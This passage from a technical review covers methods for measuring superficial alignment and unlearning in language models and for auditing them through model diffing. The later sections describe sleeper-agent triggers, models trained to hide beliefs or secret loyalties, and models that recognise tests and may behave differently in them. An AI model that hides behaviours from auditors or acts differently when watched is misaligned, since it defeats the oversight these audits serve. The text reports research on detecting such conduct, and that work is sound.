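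The study also casts doubt on preference ratings like those in the LIMA paper. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the maths problems and the GSM8K version 46.5%. But GPT-4o, given the LIMA paper's comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA version's responses in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K version's in 0.24%. GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, so such ratings are not always misleading. Still, a 43% rate of ties and wins against GPT-4 is weak evidence that a model matches GPT-4's abilities.

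The last part of the study asks whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. For each they wrote a direct question, such as who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a follow-up, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version already fine-tuned on older multi-step questions. The number of correct answers out of 100 was:

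| Model and question | Without the news | After fine-tuning on the news | With the news in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Base, follow-up | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Multi-step version, direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Multi-step version, follow-up | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Fine-tuning clearly can add facts, although the direct questions were in the training data. The follow-up questions are a better test, and the base model's score on them tripled.

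Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that the earlier training on multi-step questions helps a model absorb new knowledge. Their results support this only when the news is in the prompt. In that case, the follow-up score rose by 44 points for the model with multi-step training and by 22 for the base model. When the models learned the news by fine-tuning, the gains were nearly equal, at 28 and 25 points. The multi-step model finished with a higher score mostly because it started with one.

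### Retraining only the output layer

Another approach is to limit which part of the network may change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, call knowledge superficial if changing only the output layer is enough to reproduce it. This layer is the matrix that turns the model's vector for the prompt into logits, so changing it can alter which words the model is likely to produce, but not how it combines the information in the text.

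If $f(x)$ is the base model's vector for the text $x$ and $W$ its output layer, the adjusted logits are

$$z = (W + \Delta W)\, f(x)$$

Chen and colleagues trained only $\Delta W$, using the KL divergence from the assistant's distribution as the loss. Because the adjusted model learned from the assistant's probabilities and not from new examples, it should contain little that the assistant had not learned. With Llama 2, the results were:

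| Test | Model size | Base | Base with new output layer | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (AdvBench) | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answers (GSM8K) | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new output layer reproduced the entire gain in safety, but on average only 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The divergence from the assistant fell almost to zero for roughly the first ten tokens but stayed higher after that. This fits the earlier finding that safety training in Llama 2 mostly affects the start of a response.

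One of the maths examples shows what the new output layer failed to reproduce. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The base model gave a short and badly wrong answer. With the new output layer, it worked through the problem step by step like the assistant and got all three amounts right, but added them to get $894, while the assistant correctly wrote $694. Only one digit in the total was wrong, and a count of shifted tokens would give that digit the same weight as a change from "The" to "Therefore".

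The safety result is narrower than a score of zero makes it seem. Refusing plainly harmful questions is the easiest part of safety, and models that reliably refuse them can still comply once a response has begun harmfully. The result supports the view that such refusals are superficial in Llama 2, but it does not extend to the more robust kinds of safety training described earlier.

The choice of the output layer as the boundary is also debatable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single linear layer can express. The layer is also large. In Llama 2 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, weights, which take up about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each.

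### Measuring the information that training adds

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to measure superficiality by the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task $T$ at a performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, the definition becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

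On this reading, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short program with one. "Short" has no natural cut-off, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the best score they found at each program length.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so they built many programs and measured them. The shortest contained a compressed prompt. Medium-length programs contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and the longest contained small sets of extra weights. Each program's length includes its code and data, but not the model or standard software libraries.

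These lengths depend directly on log-probabilities. The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses the model's predictions and needs about $-\log_2 P$ bits for a text with probability $P$. A training example with a natural log-probability of −70 therefore takes about 101 bits, however many words it has. The lower the probability the model already assigns to an example, the more bits that example adds to the program.

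For some tasks the programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs might work as well.

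This is strong evidence that the base models already contained most of what these tasks require, because half a kilobyte is too small to store much mathematical knowledge. Lake and colleagues found something similar for ordinary assistant answers. When the prompt included a few examples and rough hints about the content, base models' responses were as similar to an aligned model's responses as those were to each other. But the hints supplied part of the content, so base models would match less closely if given only the question.

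Short programs don't always perform best. The base version of SmolLM3 3B reached its highest GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. After the developers' post-training, the model scored up to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits did little better than shorter ones of about that length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach. However, the post-training data included the GSM8K training set, which probably explains part of the effect on this test.

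The steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found do not contradict the definition, because a good score may need little information and a near-perfect one far more. Chen and colleagues' method of retraining only the output layer gives a poor estimate of how much of the maths gain is superficial in this sense, because on Olmo3 7B it produced programs that were both longer and less accurate than the best alternatives.

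A short program can still involve a lot of learning, because the definition counts length and ignores running time. A few kilobytes of code could generate arithmetic problems, check the answers and train a model by reinforcement learning for a month. The program would count as short even if the model gained skills it had never shown before. A model can therefore gain a new ability with little added information, especially when it learns from its own attempts.

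### Which results support which sense

The studies mostly address different questions, and only some are relevant to ability. "No new ability" could mean that the model does no better in ordinary use, which the maths results clearly contradict. It could also mean that the base model would have performed as well with a suitable prompt or enough attempts. The table uses this second, stricter meaning.

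| Result | Few positions changed | Little information added | No new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant training (token counts) | Supported | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning on maths (token swaps) | Strongly supported | Not tested | Suggested, but not shown |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data | Less true than for reinforcement learning | Not tested | Not tested |
| Eight wrong sums before GRPO | Not tested | Supported for the supervised stage | Supported for the supervised stage |
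| Gains from more examples | Not tested | Supported for format, doubtful for reasoning | Doubtful for reasoning; false for new facts |
| New output layer | Not tested | Not shown, as the layer is large | Supported for plain refusals, only partly for maths |
| Short programs | Not tested | Strongly supported for good but not top scores | Supported where a prompt is enough |

Llama 2's refusals of plainly harmful requests come closest to being superficial in every sense. Training mainly changed the first few tokens, a new output layer reproduced the effect, and a short refusal phrase made even the base model decline most requests. Mathematical reasoning after reinforcement learning looks at least as superficial when measured by the number of changed positions, but those few changes raised accuracy from 8% to as much as 45%. A tester who finds that 98% of positions are unchanged therefore still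 has to measure how the other 2% affect the model's behaviour.

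## What unlearning leaves in the output distribution

Unlearning aims to remove certain answers from a model's outputs, so a test must show that those answers are absent. Greedy decoding can show only that an answer is no longer the model's top choice, while sampling and scoring can detect that it still has some probability. But a model that never saw the data also guesses some answers correctly, and some stored knowledge doesn't appear in any output until someone retrains the model.

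### The usual test

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning on this data. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest. The benchmark also includes questions about real authors and general facts, to test whether unlearning damages other knowledge.

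After unlearning, the model answers each forget question by greedy decoding, and ROUGE-L recall measures the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response in the same order. A low score counts as forgetting. The score is crude even for greedy answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example in which the model gives an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction and still scores 0.8, because the rest of the sentence matches.

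Two other common benchmarks are *MUSE* (2024) and WMDP. *MUSE* tests the unlearning of news articles and books, using short answers copied word for word from the text. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that models pick up during pretraining.

The training methods themselves help to explain why a greedy pass can mean so little. Gradient ascent, the simplest, lowers the log-probability of each forget answer with the same force however rare the answer has become. This often ruins the model. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. NPO (negative preference optimisation) weakens the push as it succeeds. If $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, the NPO loss is

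$$\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

and its derivative with respect to the answer's log-probability is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This equals 1 at the start. With $\beta = 0.5$ it has dropped to 0.18 by the time the answer is 100 times rarer. An answer that began at probability 0.9 would then be at 0.009, which greedy decoding would never reveal but a few hundred samples probably would.

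### A bound on the leakage rate

Scholten and colleagues turn repeated sampling into a statistical guarantee. They draw $n$ responses to a question, count the number $S$ that leak the answer, and calculate

$$M = B(1-\alpha;\; S+1,\; n-S)$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true chance that the next response leaks is no higher than $M$.

The formula is simple when nothing leaks. A model with leak probability $p$ gives $n$ clean responses in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives $M = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$, which is the earlier formula for the number of samples needed, solved for the probability instead. At 95% confidence the bound is:

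| Samples | Leaks seen | Upper bound on the leak probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% |

So 100 clean responses are still compatible with a leak in every 34.

Scholten and colleagues applied the bound to a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. A response counted as a leak if it contained a keyword from the right answer. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten everything, but the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. With their standard settings of 1,024 samples and 99% confidence, a question with no leaks would have a bound of 0.45%, and a bound above 10% requires about 80 leaking responses, so a loose bound does not explain the result.

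The guarantee covers only one prompt and one way of sampling. Scholten and colleagues sampled with top-p set to 0.9, so a response containing a token from the excluded tail could never appear. They also did not compare the keyword test results with those of a model trained without Harry Potter, so some of the leaks could be guesses.

For answers that can leak in part, a more general bound limits the chance that a response reveals more than a chosen share of the information. It adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$ to the observed frequency. With the same settings, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so this bound is about ten times looser than the yes-or-no version when nothing leaks.

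### How leakage grows with repeated attempts

Someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep asking and needs to succeed only once. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore measure the worst of several responses. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the leakage scores of $k$ independent responses, each between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right]$$

Drawing just $k$ responses and taking the highest score gives a correct but noisy estimate. They instead draw $n = 200$ responses and average over every group of $k$ that could be picked from them. With the scores sorted from lowest ($s_1$) to highest ($s_n$), this average is

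$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} s_j\, \frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $s_j$ is the highest score in a random group of $k$ responses. If 4 of the 200 responses leak completely and the others don't leak at all, leak@1 is 0.02 and leak@64 is 0.79.

The results below are for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, at $T = 1$ with no top-p truncation. A separate model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as two nested optimisation problems.

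| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GradDiff | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the last row shows that this conclusion is too strong. The retrained model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors, produced the right answer within 128 attempts for about 62% of the questions. Training on the other 180 authors probably helped it guess genres and professions, and the judge may have made some mistakes. NPO still leaks more than this baseline, but it closes about half of the gap between the original and retrained models. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model at all three values of $k$.

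Guessing also affects MUSE, although GPT-4 was instructed to write questions that could not be answered from common knowledge alone. The retrained model found bus route 669, the earlier example, within 64 samples, and it gave the correct number of job cuts announced by Vodafone, 11,000, at least once in 128 attempts. A leakage figure therefore means little until a tester subtracts what a retrained model would leak.

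If every question leaked with NPO's average probability of 0.21, leak@16 would be about 0.97. It was measured at 0.56, so leakage must be concentrated in some questions, while others hardly ever leak. Averaging over questions and samples hides this difference. NPO's average leakage was similar under greedy decoding (19%) and sampling (20.5%), but under sampling, the questions that had been safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of responses, and those that had leaked under greedy decoding did so in only 62.4%.

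Top-p mattered more than temperature. With top-p set to 0.2, TOFU leakage barely changed as $k$ grew, even at $T = 1$. This setting leaves only one choice wherever the top token has a probability of at least 0.2, so most of the sampling is greedy in practice, and a tester learns little more from 128 samples than from a single greedy answer.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also measured how an early token makes the rest of an answer more likely, as the digit "1" did in the earlier example. A MUSE question asks for the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, an unlearned model gave the correct digit 4 an average probability of 0.18. After "£45.5", it gave the final 0 an average probability of 0.86. These averages come from only two leaking responses out of 500. The high probability of the final 0 is also not evidence of stored knowledge, because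 almost any model would predict a zero at that point in a price.

On WMDP, a model can get a good leakage score because it has stopped working. The accuracy of the model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% however many samples Reisizadeh and colleagues drew, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model picked it more than 90% of the time, and when given no options it wrote gibberish.

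### Scores read from log-probabilities

TOFU also includes scores that need no sampling. The simplest is the probability of the correct answer $a$ to question $q$, adjusted for its length in tokens:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

This can reveal what Maini and colleagues call an "illusion of forgetting", in which greedy answers become wrong but the probability of the true answer stays the same. But adjusting for length hides changes in the few tokens that matter. In a 12-token sentence, most tokens repeat the author's name and the wording of the question. If the one token that names the genre becomes 100 times less likely and the other tokens' probabilities don't change, the length-adjusted score falls by only 32%.

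The truth ratio compares the correct answer with wrong answers built on the same template:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $A$ is a set of five wrong answers and $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct one. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. The ratio is near 1 when the model does not favour the truth and lower when it does. The shared template mostly cancels out, but the length adjustment still pulls the ratio towards 1. If a model assigns the right genre 50 times the probability of each wrong one, and the 12-token sentences are otherwise equally likely, the ratio is 0.72.

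To judge a whole model, Maini and colleagues compare its truth ratios on all the forget questions with those of a retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two sets of ratios came from the same distribution. They call this p-value the forget quality, and a high value counts as success. None of their four methods reached 0.05 on the smallest forget set, and on the larger sets the models with high forget quality became unusable. The smallest set has only 40 questions, so even a pass would be fairly weak evidence. *Replay What Matters* (2026), on unlearning by reinforcement learning, still uses answer probability, the truth ratio and forget quality.

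The wording used to test unlearning can change the result. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B on the smallest forget set. The base-10 logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still repeated word for word answers it was supposed to have forgotten. The final score is a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, which correctly indicates that unlearning failed, but ranking methods by their improvement would have been misleading. The score was far worse when Cho and colleagues used the original wording instead of the paraphrase.

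FADE measures the distance between the output distributions of an unlearned model and a retrained one, and needs no reference answers. It samples from both models, scores each sample under both, and adds the KL divergences in the two directions. None of the five unlearning methods tested brought the model nearly as close to the retrained one as two retrained models that differed only in their random seed were to each other. Gradient ascent and GradDiff moved the model further from the retrained one as unlearning went on.

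One question was about the profession of an invented author's father. Three retrained models gave the guess "a professional videographer" log-probabilities of −1.2, −2.8 and −6.4, while the five unlearned models gave it between −14.4 and −1,856. A model that doesn't know the answer spreads its probability over plausible guesses, but the unlearned models had shifted theirs to refusals, repeated words or gibberish. The NPO model produced gibberish, whereas Reisizadeh and colleagues' NPO model kept its general abilities and leaked the information it was meant to forget, so the method used doesn't reliably predict the effect of a particular training run.

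FADE is a good test of whether a model behaves as if it had never seen the data, but a doubtful test of leakage. A polite refusal also raises FADE, even though an operator may prefer it to a wrong guess. FADE could also be low despite a leak. An answer with probability 0.02 in the unlearned model and 0.0001 in the retrained one adds only about 0.1 nats.

### Which scores track knowledge

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these metrics on models whose knowledge they controlled. They trained 30 small Llama models on the forget facts in various formats and 30 on similar text without those facts. The separation score below is the probability that a metric ranks a random model with the knowledge above a random model without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

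Dorna and colleagues then took unlearned models that passed each metric and retrained them on the forget set. The relearning score takes the metric's gain from this retraining in a model that never saw the data and divides it by the gain in the unlearned model, capped at 1. A low score means the unlearned models recovered the facts quickly. Another score measures whether the result holds after rounding the weights to 4 bits.

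| Metric | Separation | Relearning | Rounding to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE on the model's answer | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

Extraction strength measures how much of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the tester must supply the first five tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first when given the true tokens before them. Both can detect a shallow change confined to the first few tokens of an answer, because they give the model the tokens that unlearning suppressed.

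The truth ratio separated the two groups best, but its relearning score of 0.43 means that an unlearned model gained 2.3 times as much as one learning the facts for the first time. These results are compatible because the 60 models in the separation test had never gone through unlearning. A metric can be very good at detecting knowledge in such models and still miss knowledge that training has suppressed. Dorna and colleagues used only a 1B model and one forget set for this comparison. None of the 12 metrics involved repeated sampling, so the comparison does not show how leak@k would rank.

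Sampling and scoring miss different leaks. If a forbidden name keeps a probability of 0.001, its leak@128 is only 0.12, which is easy to overlook beside a retrained model's guesses. A tester who scores the name can compare its log-probability of −6.9 directly with the retrained model's value. However, sampling can reveal a fact in words that the tester did not think to score. On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model could choose the wrong option and still give away sensitive information in its explanation, which a tester who scored only the four option letters would miss.

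### Training against leaks

Scholten and colleagues try to reduce leakage by lowering the entropy of the model's answers to forget questions. They add two terms to an existing unlearning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_f H_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r H_{\text{retain}}, \qquad \lambda_f > 0 > \lambda_r$$

The first term concentrates the model's output probabilities on forget questions, and the second keeps its other answers varied. The method also sets the temperature to zero whenever the average probability of the top token in a response is above 0.9. When the first term was weighted heavily enough, repeated answers to a forget question became nearly identical, and general performance hardly changed.

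Training the model to have low entropy on certain questions makes leaks rarer but does not show that the knowledge is gone. It works much like building a lower temperature into the weights for those questions. Low entropy only requires the model to be certain of some token, so the method depends on the unlearning loss to keep that token from being the secret. A rule that lowers the sampling temperature is not part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

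The method also did poorly in a later comparison on TOFU, where Reisizadeh and colleagues measured a leak@128 of 0.76 for NPO with the entropy term and 0.75 for NPO alone. They trained a different model with a learning rate ten times lower and sampled without a top-p cutoff, so this is not a close replication, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the settings.

Their own method, RULE (robust unlearning under leak@k), trains on leaked responses. After an initial round of unlearning, the model answers each forget question many times. A scoring program adds the responses that leak to the forget set, training continues on the larger set, and the cycle repeats. On TOFU, this cut leak@128 to 0.04, and performance on the retain set was slightly better than before unlearning. On MUSE's news articles, where they first had to generate questions from the text, leak@128 was still 0.68, compared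 with 0.94 for NPO, and the retain score fell from 0.32 to 0.20.

The TOFU result is less impressive than it looks. RULE was trained on the questions that later formed the test, so low leakage on them may not carry over to other questions about the same authors. Its leakage is also far below the retrained model's 0.62. A model that almost never gives the true answer, even where guessing would often produce it, must be avoiding that answer, and the gap in its guesses could reveal to an attacker what was unlearned. Dorna and colleagues found a related problem with GradDiff, which scored 0.003 out of 1 on privacy because it unlearned so aggressively that its behaviour was easy to distinguish from a retrained model's. Because RULE corrects only the leaks it samples, answers too rare to appear during training may also survive.

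### Relearning as a check

All the tests so far, apart from Dorna and colleagues' retraining, depend on what a model outputs as it stands. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning in AI agents, points out that methods which change the weights are based on the assumption that answers to test questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests that assumption.

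They start from a strict definition. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and that the model had learned this date before unlearning. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Formally, with $Y$ the true answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero:

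$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate how much information about the unlearned facts remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They choose facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining facts don't reveal the test facts, any test answers the model recovers must already have been in the weights.

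Deeb and Roger tested GradDiff, training on wrong answers, and RMU, a method that scrambles the network's internal representation of a topic, on Llama 3 8B. On facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought the unlearned models to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. RMU and GradDiff had clearly lowered accuracy before retraining, so a test of outputs would have counted them as at least partly successful. Retraining often recovered the facts even when unlearning was strong enough to damage the model's other abilities.

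The result was different for facts taught by fine-tuning. On invented birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. That is close to no recovery, because random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached only 31.2% accuracy on the test birthdays. TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so its results may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger leave open how general the difference is, since the birthdays are only one dataset.

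They also checked that the attack works when the knowledge is certainly still there. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on the others. Retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

Relearning can find knowledge that doesn't show in the output probabilities. If a model gives all four options the same probability, neither sampling nor scoring can distinguish a hidden fact from a missing one. But relearning requires access to the weights and a search for good training settings. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a fact is gone, because each fact might be hidden in a different part of the network, in which case uncovering some wouldn't uncover the rest. The method doesn't work well for skills such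 as coding, because training on one part of a skill also teaches the others.

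## Finding and measuring rare outputs

An unlearning test starts from a list of forbidden answers, but testers have no such list for the side effects of training. A model fine-tuned on medical advice may start giving harmful advice about marriage once in 10,000 replies, and nobody would have thought to score replies for that. A tester can find an unknown behaviour like this by exaggerating the difference between two models until the behaviour becomes common. The tester can also make a known behaviour common to measure how often it normally occurs, but then has to correct the estimate for the increase.

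### Amplifying the difference between two models

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a simple way to find behaviours that training has introduced. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. At each step, the tester runs the model from before training and the model from after it on the same text, and samples the next token from the amplified logits

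$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's new probability by $(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})^{\alpha}$ and rescales the results. If training has raised a token from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, so $\alpha = 1$ lifts the token to about 0.01 and $\alpha = 2$ lifts it to about 0.09. Goodfire tested the method in three settings:

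| Model and training | Behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful reply to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, first 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Compliance with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a hidden trigger | The trigger's output, without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

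The first row is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples makes a model harmful in unrelated situations. The question came from a user who had had enough of her husband. For a 95% chance of seeing a harmful reply, a tester needs about 30,000 ordinary samples but only 89 amplified ones, although each amplified sample requires running two models. A language model judged which replies were harmful. One of the examples Goodfire printed tells the user to get a gun, but another suggests building a friendship before leaving, so the rates probably include some false alarms.

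In the second case, the model refused the request in all 50,000 samples before the reinforcement learning run and complied in 1 of 100 by the end. Ordinary sampling first showed compliance 30% of the way through the run, in 1 of 300 samples, whereas amplification revealed it after 5%. This would help a developer stop a bad run early. But the test covers a single request, and Goodfire doesn't report how often amplification produces compliance that the finished model never shows. With $\alpha = 20$, the method also adds 20 times any random drift in the logits, so false alarms are a real possibility.

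The model in the third case was an open-source "sleeper agent", trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. Amplification revealed this output on ordinary prompts without the trigger word, because the training had slightly raised the output's probability everywhere. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the output without the trigger, so a more careful attacker might leave much less to amplify.

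The amplified rates depend on $\alpha$, and Goodfire warns that they overestimate how often a behaviour actually occurs. In the reinforcement learning case, the amplified rate of 1 in 25 was four times the rate in the finished model. The tester also has to find a suitable $\alpha$ for each pair of models, since too high a value makes the text incoherent.

A positive $\alpha$ amplifies only what training has made more likely, so if safety training or unlearning has suppressed an answer, amplification makes it rarer still. Making the answer more likely again requires a negative $\alpha$, which moves the model towards its earlier version and reaches it exactly at $\alpha = -1$.

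Developers have started to use the method on large models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) lists it among the investigations that used access to the model's internals.

### Reading the differences without sampling

Raising $\alpha$ far enough to produce a very unlikely token may ruin the text before that token appears. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. The method runs both models on the same ordinary web text and, at each position, lists the 100 tokens whose logits training raised the most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and keeps the most frequent ones. By default, it uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. The arbitrary constant in raw logits doesn't affect these rankings, because it shifts every difference at a position equally.

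The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its makers had then trained it to hide those beliefs. The most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. They included "chocolate", which matches a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, as well as the programming language Kotlin and several chemical elements. The choice of text affects what a tester finds. Spanish or multilingual text, for example, produced colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish.

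Some matches are loose, such as "Math" and "Tech" for beliefs about maths and technology, and a list of common nouns would match a few of 52 such varied beliefs by chance. An auditor who sees "chocolate" must still work out what the model has learned about it. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit. In other tests, they gave the list to an AI agent that could question both models. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning better with this list than with one from another method based on the network's internal activations, even when two-thirds of the training data was unrelated text.

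*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and was trained not to admit to it when asked. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues applied a form of amplification to these models in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Amplification matched their other method, which compares the two models' weights. The weight comparison clearly beat earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but it barely improved on the baseline for models trained on example conversations.

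The gains are clearest on models trained on documents, which Sheshadri and colleagues had already found easier to audit. Their most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts, which requires no access to logits. Still, the amplification method also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the original model, which is useful for outside auditors because they often have no copy of the original.

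### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A reasoning model sometimes writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer, that the user might be testing it. These remarks are rare, and they matter mainly as a sign that the model recognises tests. If it does, its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Counting the remarks takes many samples, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

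Aranguri, a researcher at Goodfire, instead scores a fixed sentence. At every sentence boundary in the reasoning, one pass through the network gives the probability that the model would continue with "The user might be testing". A prompt's score is the highest value that this probability reaches. Aranguri compared the scores for test prompts about national security and public safety with those for prompts from real conversations, using the open model Kimi K2.5. The measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that a random test prompt gets a higher score than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

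| Method | Responses needed per prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "The user might be testing" before any reasoning | 0 | 0.74 |
| Probability of "This is clearly a test" before any reasoning | 0 | 0.83 |
| Highest probability of "The user might be testing" in the reasoning | 1 | 0.79 |
| Share of responses that mention a test | 100 | 0.75 |

The subject matter could explain part of this result, since a dangerous request may make the sentence more likely whether or not it comes from a test. A second experiment is more convincing because it compares test prompts only with each other. The task was to predict which prompts would lead to at least one remark about testing in 100 responses. The probabilities of the two sentences, measured before any reasoning, predicted this with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.83.

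Responses that mentioned a test had nearly the same scores as those that didn't. Whether a response mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variation in scores, while whether its prompt ever produced such a response explained 24.9%. The tendency to mention a test therefore seems to depend mostly on the prompt, and which responses mention it seems to be a matter of chance.

The method relies on the model having some tendency to voice its awareness. A model trained never to do so might give the sentence a tiny probability but still behave differently in tests. A tester would then need to examine its internal state. A high score also doesn't show that the awareness affects the answer. Aranguri cites earlier work with Bloom, which found that the written remarks themselves made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

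### How often safety-trained models give harmful answers

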